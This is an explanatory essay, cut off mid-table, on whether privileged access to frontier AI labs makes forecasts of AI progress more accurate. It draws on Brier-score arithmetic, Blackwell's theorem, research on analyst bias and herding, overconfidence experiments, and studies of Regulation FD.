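# Whether privileged access to frontier AI labs makes forecasts of AI progress and risk more accurate

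## What access to a frontier lab gives, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and what harm they may cause. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep much of the relevant information private. Forecasters with privileged access can see some of a lab's non-public models, data or plans, or talk to its staff, while other forecasters cannot. Few studies have directly tested whether this access makes forecasts about AI more accurate.

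Whether access makes forecasts more accurate matters because other people act on what those with access conclude. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Within five days, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had rebuilt its forecasts around that estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that even the most bullish of them had previously given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. They now all thought it would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved strongly towards shorter timelines, "if we take the METR report at face value". Readers had little choice but to take it at face value, because Anthropic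 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Investors also defer to insiders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay on superintelligence in June 2024 and launched a hedge fund the next month. Admirers followed its quarterly filings for clues about AI stocks, as Son reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (2026), until its assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion in July 2026. A week later, Stanciuc reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (2026) that the fund had returned to the market with a $400 million bet. The crash is weak evidence about Aschenbrenner's forecasts, because a fund with reported leverage of up to 400% can fail after a brief fall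 in share prices even if its manager is right about AI.

### Who sees what

Employees and leaders see the most. Researchers can use models before release, read the results of training runs and hear what their colleagues expect. Executives also see revenue, release schedules, and plans for how many chips the company will have and what it will run on them. Few people see all of this. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck points out that labs keep parts of their work from their own staff. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. Employees hear rumours about rival labs but mostly have to wait for the news like everybody else.

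Buck guesses that joining a frontier lab would be about as useful as seeing public news and industry rumours 2.5 months early, which is close to the median answer of the lab staff Buck asked. This estimate measures usefulness for making AI go well, which is broader than forecasting accuracy. Buck also already talks to lab researchers all the time, so a forecaster without such contacts would presumably gain more.

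The lead has sometimes been much longer. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how performance depends on a model's size and the amount of its training data, before DeepMind published them. Buck thinks competition has since shortened these leads, because a lab that delays releasing a finished model risks falling behind. Anthropic, for instance, published evaluation results for its model Mythos one month after deploying it internally, while the model was still unreleased. The lead could grow again if one lab got far enough ahead that it no longer worried about its rivals.

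Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a lab for a time with access close to an employee's. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team at Anthropic reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Other reviewers work from a narrower set of documents. Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of one of the company's risk reports.

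Labs set conditions on this access. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Each company also had a contractual right to redact non-public information from what METR published, and could leave the pilot without public notice before approving any disclosure. Access can also differ between colleagues. Cotra, who works at METR, drew far-reaching conclusions from its work at Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

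Specialists in model testing have a vocabulary for degrees of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

- Black-box access: the tester can put questions to the model and observe its outputs.
- Grey-box access: the tester also gets a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
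- White-box access: the tester has the internals in full.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and internal evaluation results. This kind of access probably matters most to a forecaster. Full access to one model's internals may reveal abilities that don't appear in its public version, but forecasting progress requires knowing the trend across models and the inputs driving it. According to the same paper, outsiders often get only black-box access, and at the developer's discretion.

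Governments that rely on labs' discretion for access can be refused it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models. The White House wanted a US review first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It is also hard to establish what American testers see, because the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety (CAISSI) have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026). Government advisers cleared to read confidential material depend on what testers and labs share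 with the government.

Journalists mostly learn about a lab from people, through interviews, arranged visits, and sources who describe internal meetings or hand over documents. They hear employees' opinions and sometimes learn release dates, but they can rarely check either against the lab's own data.

### What a lab decides and what nobody knows yet

Inside information includes very different kinds of fact. Some of it concerns the lab's own decisions, such as when to release a model, what to charge for it and how much compute to spend on the next one. Someone who has seen the release schedule should forecast a release date better than someone who hasn't, although schedules slip. A lab also has facts it has measured but not published, such as last month's revenue or the test scores of a finished model. In both cases, a forecaster with access already knows part of the answer.

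A lab's staff cannot look up how well the next, larger training run will work, because it has not happened. They also cannot look up what competitors will release, how customers will respond, whether legislators will step in or whether a model will cause a serious accident. They may have better evidence on some of these questions, but Buck's own examples show that their expectations can still be far off. The reception of ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, and it apparently surprised employees of US labs too.

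A good record of forecasting release dates is weak evidence that the same person can forecast when superintelligence will arrive. Many of the forecasts governments care about most, including nearly all forecasts of catastrophe, are about things nobody has yet seen.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened, measured by a stated score. For a quantity, such as next year's revenue, the score can simply be the size of the error. For events that either happen or do not, forecasters give probabilities, and the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

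Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

This score depends on two abilities, calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

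Suppose a lab plans ten product launches and seven happen on time. An insider, meaning a current employee or leader, has heard confident talk about all ten and gives each a 90% chance. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.1² = 0.01 for each success and 0.9² = 0.81 for each failure, so the insider's average is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. An outsider who knows only that about 70% of such launches happen on schedule gives each a 70% chance and scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The outsider's lower score is better, and the advantage comes entirely from calibration, since the outsider doesn't know which launches are in trouble.

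Now let the insider know which three will fail, and give those 10% and the rest 90%. Every squared gap is 0.01, and so is the score. Partial knowledge can be enough to win, while a false tip is expensive:

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Insider who trusts every plan | 90% for all ten | 0.25 |
| Outsider who knows the usual rate | 70% for all ten | 0.21 |
| Insider who spots all three failures | 10% for those three, 90% for the rest | 0.01 |
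| Insider who spots one failure | 10% for that one, 90% for the rest | 0.17 |
| Insider who wrongly doubts one success | 10% for that one, 90% for the rest | 0.33 |

When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the Brier score equals C − D + U. C, the calibration error, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events in its group happened. D, discrimination, is the average squared gap between those group frequencies and the overall frequency. U depends only on the events and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for those in the table. The insider who trusts every plan has C = 0.04 and D = 0, for a score of 0.25. The outsider has C = 0 and D = 0, for a score of 0.21. The insider who spots all three failures has C = 0.01 and D = 0.21, for a score of 0.01. Access to a lab could plausibly raise both D, by showing which projects are in trouble, and C, by surrounding the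 forecaster with confident colleagues. Data are needed to determine which effect is larger.

Ten launches would be too few to tell whether the 90% forecasts were well calibrated. Even if they were perfectly calibrated and the launches were independent, seven or fewer launches would succeed about 7% of the time. AI questions with known answers have been scarce. A review of earlier work by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a 2023 analysis of every AI question that had by then resolved on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. There were 152 questions, of which only 64 were yes-or-no. Forecasts about 2040 or human extinction cannot be scored yet.

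### Separating access from the people who have it

Even with plenty of scored forecasts, comparing insiders with outsiders would not isolate the effect of access. People inside labs differ from people outside in skill, in how closely they follow AI and in how fast they expect it to move, and many insiders differed in these ways before they gained access. The gap between the two groups' average scores combines the effect of access with the gap that would have existed without it. Suppose outsiders average 0.21 and insiders 0.18, where lower scores are better. If the insiders would have scored 0.15 without access, because they understand machine learning better, then access worsened their score by 0.03 even though they still beat the outsiders.

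The labs' choice of whom to admit adds to the problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in assessing frontier models among the things evaluators need. This requirement is sensible, but it means the people let in would probably forecast better than average even without access. It is harder to tell whether optimism makes insiders' forecasts more or less accurate. People who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to join a lab, and may then own shares in it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which collects forecasts from AI experts, reports that the vast majority expect progress far short of the imminent superintelligence that lab leaders warn about. The leaders may know something the panel does not. They may equally have become leaders because they already believed superintelligence was near, or find the belief useful for raising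 money. The gap by itself is consistent with all of these explanations.

Outsiders are also a selected group. Among the people who volunteered forecasts for Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. A lab employee who outscored this group would have beaten mostly junior AI professionals with short timelines rather than the general public.

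An access lottery would deal with most of this. If a lab admitted a random half of a pool of willing forecasters and then scored everyone on the same questions, a difference in scores larger than chance would be due to access. Without a lottery, four kinds of evidence help in different ways.

**Access removed by law.** When a rule ends private briefings, as Regulation FD did for US stock analysts in 2000, researchers can compare the same people before and after, while their skill and temperament stay roughly constant. The comparison also reflects anything else that changed in those years, and the analysts were forecasting company earnings, which are more regular than AI progress.

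Asking two groups of forecasters the same questions stops one from looking better merely because its questions were easier, and it can expose errors the groups share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* describes an earlier comparison in which AI experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in past tournaments) both underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. The people in the two groups still differ, and an AI expert has not necessarily seen anything confidential.

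Lab leaders and staff make dated predictions in public, and anyone can score them once the date has passed. The scores show how often the predictions were right, but judging whether access helped also requires outsiders' forecasts of the same events. Vague wording can distort the count, and so can remembering only the striking predictions.

A case study of one episode, such as an evaluator's stay inside a lab, can trace what the forecaster saw, what the lab withheld, and which evidence changed the forecaster's mind. It can show how access might help or mislead, but a single episode can't establish how often forecasters are wrong.

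## How inside information can improve a forecast or spoil it

A forecaster with access to a lab can ignore what it reveals, so an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse with an extra signal, meaning any observation that bears on the answer. The general result is a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell extended in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture from QuantEcon, gives the form economists usually use. If someone could produce signal B by adding random noise to signal A, then everyone who updates their beliefs correctly can expect to do at least as well with A as with B, whatever they have to decide. For example, A could be a lab's own test score and B a rumour about that score, which is a noisy copy of it.

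Suppose 70 of a lab's next 100 product launches will happen on time, and the lab rates each launch green or red in an internal status report. Of the 80 green launches, 60 happen on time (75%), and so do 10 of the 20 red ones (50%). An outsider who gives every launch a 70% chance has a Brier score of 0.21, as before. An insider who gives the green launches a 75% chance and the red ones 50% has a score of 0.20 (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5).

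With squared-error scores such as this one, the expected gain equals the average squared change the signal makes to a correct forecast. Here the forecast moves by 0.05 for 80% of the launches and by 0.20 for the rest, so the gain is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.01. The expected gain can't be negative because it is an average of squares. Blackwell's result concerns this average, and the insider still does worse than the outsider on some launches, including the ten red ones that happen on time.

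The result also assumes that the forecaster gives the signal its correct weight, gives up nothing to get it, and cares only about accuracy. Real forecasters often break these assumptions. Giving the signal the wrong weight can be enough to reverse the result. If the insider trusts the status report too much, and gives green launches 90% and red ones 10%, the score rises to 0.25, which is worse than the outsider's 0.21, even though the report is as informative as before.

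Inside access takes up attention. An insider who spends the week in internal meetings and stops following rival labs gains some information but misses other information. Blackwell's theorem cannot rank that insider against an outsider who reads everything public, because neither could reconstruct what the other knows.

### Bias as the price of access

Until October 2000, managers of US companies could choose which sell-side analysts to brief in private. These analysts work for brokerages and publish earnings forecasts. *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) models an analyst who wants the smallest possible expected squared error and gets more help from managers by predicting good results. To get that help, the analyst has to publish a forecast somewhat higher than the one they believe.

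Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors around it. Let b be the upward bias and V(b) the variance, which falls as the bias buys more help:

Mean squared error = b² + V(b)

Suppose an analyst without inside access makes unbiased forecasts with an error variance of 9. To gain access, the analyst accepts a bias of 1, and the inside information cuts the variance to 4. Mean squared error, which is squared bias plus variance, falls from 9 to 1 + 4 = 5, so the forecast is more accurate despite the bias. In this example, access improves accuracy as long as the bias is below √5, or about 2.2.

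If managers reward even slight optimism with extra help, the most accurate forecast is always a biased one, because a small bias adds very little error. A bias of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error, and a bias of 0.01 adds only 0.0001. If V(b) is the forecast's variance at bias b, the best bias satisfies 2b = −V′(b). At that point, a little more bias would add as much squared error as the extra help would remove.

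Lim found that individual analysts' forecasts were consistent with the model's prediction that bias varies with the characteristics of the analyst and the company. In *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, Ke and Yu (2006) also found that analysts whose bias followed the pattern that managers seem to prefer made more accurate forecasts than their peers.

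Readers gain most from such a forecast if they know its bias. If they know it is 1, they can subtract it and reduce the mean squared error to 4. For everyone else, the forecast is too high about 69% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. Capture, in which a forecaster's judgment shifts towards the interests of those who grant access, is hard to diagnose from a track record because a forecaster may become more accurate after gaining access while still biasing every forecast in the same direction.

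The amount of shading should also depend on how far ahead the forecast is. *Do Analysts Trade off Bias and Uncertainty?* (Aiolfi, Rodriguez and Timmermann, 2008) models a case where underestimating a company's earnings hurts an analyst more than overestimating them by the same amount, for instance because it makes top executives harder to reach. The analyst's best forecast then exceeds their true expectation by ψσ²/2, where ψ measures this asymmetry and σ² is the variance of earnings given what the analyst knows. Doubling the standard deviation σ quadruples the bias. If earnings follow a random walk, meaning each year's change is unpredictable, the bias grows in proportion to how far ahead the analyst is forecasting.

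Forecasts for the companies in the Dow Jones index mostly fit this. Twelve months ahead, analysts were too optimistic, and their errors had a standard deviation of 12 cents per share. One month ahead, the standard deviation was under three cents, and the forecasts were unbiased or slightly too low. Aiolfi and colleagues argue that irrational analysts would have no reason to produce a bias that shrinks so steadily. That doesn't seem to follow, because analysts who were merely hopeful would also lower their forecasts as the quarterly results arrived. But hope is a poorer explanation for the slightly low forecasts at the end, which suit managers who want a target they can easily beat.

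If AI forecasters face similar incentives, their long-range forecasts should be the most biased, since those are the most uncertain and can't be checked for years. The direction of the bias is less obvious than it is for earnings forecasts. A lab raising money may welcome predictions of rapid progress and low estimates of the risk of a serious accident. Embedded evaluators may feel some of the same pressure, because they need the lab's consent to return.

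### Copying and shared evidence

Forecasters want to look competent as well as be accurate. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers whose employers cannot tell whether they are able. Able managers receive informative signals about the same truth, so they tend to agree, while the others receive noise and agree only by chance. An employer will therefore treat disagreement with a colleague as a sign of low ability. A manager who decides second may copy the first even when their own evidence points the other way, because a mistake damages their reputation less if someone else has made it too.

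Brett Trueman applied similar reasoning to stock analysts in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994). An analyst may publish a forecast close to those already announced, or close to what everyone expected beforehand, even when private information justifies a more extreme one. Readers then don't learn the private information, and they mistake the forecasts for independent opinions.

Insiders can make the same mistake without copying anyone. Staff at one lab read the same results and hear the same plans, and if the plans are too optimistic, most of them will be too optimistic as well. The cost appears when somebody averages their forecasts. Suppose that each of n forecasters makes unbiased forecasts with an error variance of s², and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the summed errors is ns² + n(n − 1)rs², because there are n individual variances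 and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different forecasters. Dividing by n² gives the variance for the average forecast:

Variance of the average's error = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

More forecasters shrink (1 − r)/n towards zero. They do nothing about r, which represents the errors that the forecasters share.

Suppose that outsiders' forecast errors have a standard deviation of s = 3 and a pairwise correlation of r = 0.2. Insiders are individually better, with s = 2, but share much more of their evidence, so r = 0.8. The average of twenty outsiders' forecasts then has an error variance of 9 × (0.2 + 0.8/20) = 2.16, while the average of twenty insiders' forecasts has an error variance of 4 × (0.8 + 0.2/20) = 3.24.

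| Forecasters in each group | Error variance, outsiders' average | Error variance, insiders' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 3.24 | 3.36 |
| 20 | 2.16 | 3.24 |
| No limit | 1.80 | 3.20 |

A single insider is much more accurate than a single outsider, but groups of five or more outsiders are more accurate than groups of the same number of insiders. The combined forecast of six outsiders, with a variance of 3.00, would be more accurate than that of any number of insiders.

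These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on r, the correlation between the insiders' errors. If r were 0.5, the average of twenty insiders would have a variance of 2.10 and would be slightly more accurate. A panel drawn from several labs might have a correlation that low, since its members would share less evidence, but herding would raise it again.

Readers who take close agreement among insiders as a sign of certainty can also end up trusting the less accurate group. In the original example, individual insiders' forecasts scatter around their shared view with a standard deviation of only √(4 × 0.2), or about 0.9, while outsiders' forecasts scatter by about 2.7. Yet the average of twenty insiders has a typical error of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the outsiders' average.

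Combining the two groups' forecasts would be better still. If their errors were unrelated, the midpoint between the two averages would have an error variance of (2.16 + 3.24)/4 = 1.35. The gain would be smaller in practice, because insiders and outsiders read much of the same public material.

### More information and more confidence

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published the classic experiment on how people weigh extra information. The 32 participants read the life story of a man called Joseph Kidd in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about him, choosing among five answers and estimating the probability that their choice was right. They could not look the answers up in the file, so they had to judge from a general impression of Kidd's personality. Some participants were psychologists and others were graduate students or undergraduates, but the groups'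 ratings did not differ significantly, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

Oskamp's participants got 26% of the answers right after the first part and 28% after the last, while guessing would have given 20%. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

Paul Slovic, another psychologist, found something similar among handicappers, experts who predict the results of horse races. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts, describes his experiment. From a list of 88 facts on a typical past-performance chart, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, eight handicappers each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most like to have. The researchers supplied those facts for 40 real races, with the horses' identities hidden. Each handicapper predicted the top five horses in every race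 four times, with more facts each time, and stated his confidence.

On average, the eight handicappers were as accurate with five facts as with 40. Three became less accurate as they learned more, two improved, and three stayed about the same, but all eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence had matched their accuracy when they had five facts, so the extra information left them worse calibrated.

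Slovic presented the results in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. In the extract that Big Al reposted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), Slovic adds that when the handicappers judged the same race a second time, they changed their rankings more if they had a lot of information. This suggests that useful facts can fail to improve a forecast because they also make the forecaster's judgment less consistent, which may cancel out their benefit.

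Neither experiment closely resembles access to a lab. Oskamp's file barely helped anyone answer the questions, so the study can't show what people do with good evidence. Slovic's handicappers received the facts they valued most at the start, which left less for later facts to add. There were also only eight handicappers. In both experiments, people returned to the same case several times, so some of their confidence may have come from familiarity.

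Later experiments also found a gap between confidence and accuracy, though they don't imply that more information is useless. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one of them, described in The Health Care Blog's *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), college-football experts predicted the outcomes of games. Tsai and colleagues conclude that people don't allow for their own limited ability to use additional information.

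Extra information can also make a forecast worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports a betting experiment with real money in which basketball fans earned less when they knew the teams' names, though they believed the names helped. Knowing the names led them to rely less on the statistics. A forecaster who has met the team behind a product could similarly overlook how often such products are late. Forecasters may also give a fact more weight simply because it is secret.

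On the other side, *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* found that people who gathered more information performed better. The evidence is correlational, and these people also tended to be more open-minded, so some of their success may have had other causes. The paper also limits its conclusion to cases where the available information predicts the outcome. A lab's release schedule clearly meets that condition, but it is much less certain that the lab's expectations about the 2030s do.

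Feedback also seems to improve forecasts. Bridge players, oddsmakers and weather forecasters regularly find out whether they were right, and they show little overconfidence, according to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Lab staff get such feedback on their forecasts of launch dates and training runs, but nobody has had any on forecasts of superintelligence.

People with access may not know how much it changed their minds. In a study that the CIA chapter describes, stock analysts predicted the long-term price gains of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to each variable. In such studies, researchers have repeatedly found that a statistical model of experts' judgments describes their reasoning better than the experts do. Experts overestimate the weight they give to minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. A sincere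 insider who attributes a forecast to confidential evidence may therefore be wrong about what produced it.

### Where access should help most

The value of more data depends on whether analysts know how to turn them into an answer. The CIA chapter gives the example of judging a military division's combat readiness. Analysts broadly agree on what to measure and how to combine the measurements, so better data lead fairly directly to better judgments. Political analysts have no such agreed method, and their conclusions depend at least as much on their assumptions as on their data.

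Next month's release date is much more like combat readiness. Access should therefore help most with near-term facts that the company controls or has already measured, less with next year's test scores, and least with distant or society-wide outcomes, such as when AI will replace most workers or whether it will cause a catastrophe.

A small bias matters more when access brings little useful information. Suppose an outsider's forecast of a release date has an error variance of 10, and inside information would remove 8 of it. Even if access also introduces a bias of 1, mean squared error falls from 10 to 2 + 1 = 3. For a distant outcome with a variance of 100, the same access might remove only 0.5, and mean squared error would rise from 100 to 99.5 + 1 = 100.5. Lim's analyst would accept the bias only in the first case, but a forecaster who wants to remain welcome at the lab may have to accept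 it in both.

Some secrets could help with questions about the more distant future. The CIA chapter argues that accuracy depends on having the right values for the key variables and a correct model of how they relate, while further detail mostly raises confidence. Access to a lab usually supplies values, such as an unpublished test score. But some lab staff also knew early about the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe a relation between variables and can help forecast models that nobody has trained yet. If labs hold more knowledge of this kind, insiders should also have an advantage on capability questions a few years out, though probably a much smaller one on legislation or accidents.

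Each of these problems should show up differently in the data. Captured forecasters should err in the direction their hosts prefer, especially at long range, and should have less reason to do so once their access ends. Where insiders share most of their evidence, they should agree closely even when they are wrong, and their lead over outsiders should shrink or vanish when each group's forecasts are averaged. Overconfident insiders should be better than outsiders at telling which events are more likely, but worse calibrated, with probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Overconfidence should be mildest on questions that resolve often enough for insiders to learn from their mistakes.

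## What happened to analysts' accuracy when selective disclosure was banned in 2000

Before October 2000, an analyst forecasting a US company's earnings could phone its managers and ask how the quarter was going. In a 2001 survey described in *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2002), about 90% of sell-side analysts said they had regularly interviewed top managers one to one, and 80% said they had regularly requested and received guidance on earnings. Managers could be franker in private because they worried less about lawsuits, or about competitors and trade unions learning what they said. They also used these conversations to steer analysts towards earnings forecasts the company could meet or beat.

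The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, objected to this selective disclosure for two main reasons. People with early news of earnings could profit at the expense of people without it, and analysts might slant their reports to keep getting briefings. The SEC gave both reasons in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted Regulation FD. The rule took effect on October 23, 2000.

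Under Regulation FD, a company that deliberately gives material non-public information to brokers, investment managers or shareholders likely to trade on it must publish the same information at the same time. If an official discloses such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the disclosure. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. For example, a manager who privately tells an analyst that earnings will be higher than, lower than or even the same as analysts expect has probably broken the rule.

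The SEC still allowed companies to share information privately with their lawyers, bankers and accountants, with anyone who expressly agreed to keep it confidential, and with credit-rating agencies that published their ratings. (The current text, eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, no longer exempts rating agencies.) The rule does not apply to conversations with journalists or to foreign companies that qualify as "foreign private issuers". Analysts may still collect immaterial details in private and combine them with what they already know, which lawyers call the mosaic theory.

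Brokerages and analysts' associations warned that the ban would lead companies to say less and that analysts would struggle to make reliable forecasts. The SEC and groups representing small investors replied that highly paid analysts would simply have to do more research. Mohanram and Sunder, two accounting researchers, describe this debate in an early account of their work.

Surveys could not settle the dispute, since both sides had an interest in the answer. *Regulation Fair Disclosure Revisited* (Unger, 2001), written by the one SEC commissioner who had voted against the rule, collected eight surveys. In one, 57% of investment analysts and portfolio managers thought companies were releasing less substantive information. In another, only 24% of companies' investor relations staff said they were providing less, and 28% said they were providing more.

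The ban removed much, but not all, of the analysts' access. About 70% of sell-side analysts reported less one-to-one contact with managers, and 80% reported less guidance. Yet 80% of companies in one of Unger's surveys still held private meetings, while the proportion willing to review an analyst's earnings model fell from 81% to 53%. Share prices also suggest that less news was leaking. *Is news really news?* found that company-specific price movements used to be about as large on days without public news as on days with it, but became larger on news days after the US and the EU restricted selective disclosure. Studies of Regulation FD therefore measure the effect of losing some private guidance, and cutting analysts off entirely might have had a larger effect.

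### Larger errors and wider disagreement

Agrawal and Chadha looked at forecasts for the quarters ending in December 2000, March 2001 and June 2001, and compared them with forecasts for the same quarters in earlier years. They divided each error by the company's share price so that they could combine companies of different sizes:

Scaled error = |actual earnings per share − forecast| / share price

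The study split the forecasts for each quarter into two periods of about two months, giving six comparisons. Individual analysts' average error rose in all six. In the five where the rise was statistically significant, it ranged from 44% to 119% and averaged 68%. If the ban caused all of that 68% increase, private guidance had been reducing the average error by about 40% (1 − 1/1.68).

The typical forecast worsened less. The median individual error rose in all four comparisons for 2001, by an average of 47%. The consensus is the median of the analysts' forecasts for a company. Its median error rose in three of the six comparisons and fell significantly in the other three, by 7% to 21%. Average errors seem to have risen sharply because a small number of companies became much harder to forecast.

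Agrawal and Chadha also compared each analyst with the same analyst's earlier forecasts for the same company, so that differences in skill would not distort the result. Errors still rose, both for individuals and for the consensus. In the earlier of the two forecasting periods, the average rise was 0.6% of the share price, or 30 cents on a $50 share. The rise was probably smaller for a typical large company, since errors rose much more at companies worth $200 million or less. They also rose more at companies that were losing money.

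The published version, *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal, Chadha and Chen, 2006), covers nearly ten years of quarterly forecasts. LeCompte, summarising a 2005 draft, gives the dates as March 1995 to June 2004. Forecasts again became less accurate, both individually and as a consensus, particularly early forecasts and those for smaller companies. Dispersion, the spread among analysts' forecasts, also increased, and the increase grew over time. The raw dispersion figures for the first three quarters after the ban had been mixed.

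Other studies mostly found wider disagreement among analysts too. *Regulation Fair Disclosure, Analyst Following, and Analyst Forecast Dispersion* (Irani and Karamanou, 2003) found more disagreement and fewer analysts following each company. *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information* (Bailey, Li and colleagues, 2003) also found more disagreement, and signs that analysts had more trouble forecasting beyond the current quarter. However, *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) found no reliable change in forecast errors or disagreement.

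Forecasts can become more dispersed without becoming less accurate. Before the ban, analysts often agreed because managers had told them much the same thing. Without that guidance, they had to rely more on their own work, so they disagreed more. Agrawal and colleagues found that the consensus became less accurate, as did individual forecasts, so even if analysts' separate errors partly cancelled out, this didn't make up for the loss.

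### Analysts who did their own research

Mohanram and Sunder came to a different conclusion about accuracy. They compared forecasts from November 2000 to June 2001 with forecasts for the same companies and fiscal quarters a year earlier. The average error rose from 4.9 to 6.2 cents per share, or 27%. As a percentage of the share price, it rose from 0.22% to 0.39%, or 77%. Share prices fell between the two periods, which may explain much of the difference between these increases. Agrawal and Chadha checked for this problem by dividing errors by expected sales instead of share prices, and got similar results.

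When Mohanram and Sunder then controlled for the large, unexpected fall in earnings that many companies suffered at about the time of the ban, they found that the ban had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. The published version of their study also found no loss of accuracy, according to Kellogg Insight's *Savvy Financial Analysts Adapt to Regulation ‘Fair Disclosure’* (2007). That version covers October 1999 to December 2001 and includes only companies with at least four forecasts both before and after the ban.

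Mohanram and Sunder also used the spread of analysts' forecasts and the error of the average forecast to estimate how precise the analysts' shared and individual information was. Most of the error comes from shared information when forecasts are close together but all wrong in the same direction, and from individual information when they are spread widely around the right answer. In the early results, shared information became less precise after the ban while individual information became more precise, leaving the total about the same. In the published version, individual information again became more precise, but shared information did not become less precise.

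Sunder gives the example of an analyst who can no longer get a retailer's sales projections from a contact inside the company. The analyst might instead visit shops, count the customers, estimate their spending and combine that estimate with figures on consumer spending. Some analysts did this kind of work. In May 2001 Gary Yablon, who covered shipping for Credit Suisse First Boston, chartered a bus and took 25 clients to the New Jersey docks to ask executives and longshoremen about cargo. Colarusso (2001), in *Back to basics regulation fair disclosure*, reports that Yablon had been an analyst for more than ten years and had never made the five-mile trip before.

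Shop visits take time, and the average analyst at large brokerages covered one company fewer after the ban. Analysts also moved from heavily followed companies towards neglected ones. The forecasts may have been just as accurate, but they took more work to produce.

#### Who lost their advantage

If private guidance had made some analysts look more accurate than others, the differences between them should have shrunk when the guidance stopped. Mohanram and Sunder sorted analysts into four groups by their accuracy between 1997 and November 1999, then tracked each group's errors in the months before and after the ban. The errors below are percentages of the share price.

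| Accuracy from 1997 to 1999 | Average error before the ban | Average error after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Best quarter of analysts | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| Second-best quarter | 0.22% | 0.38% |
| Third-best quarter | 0.25% | 0.38% |
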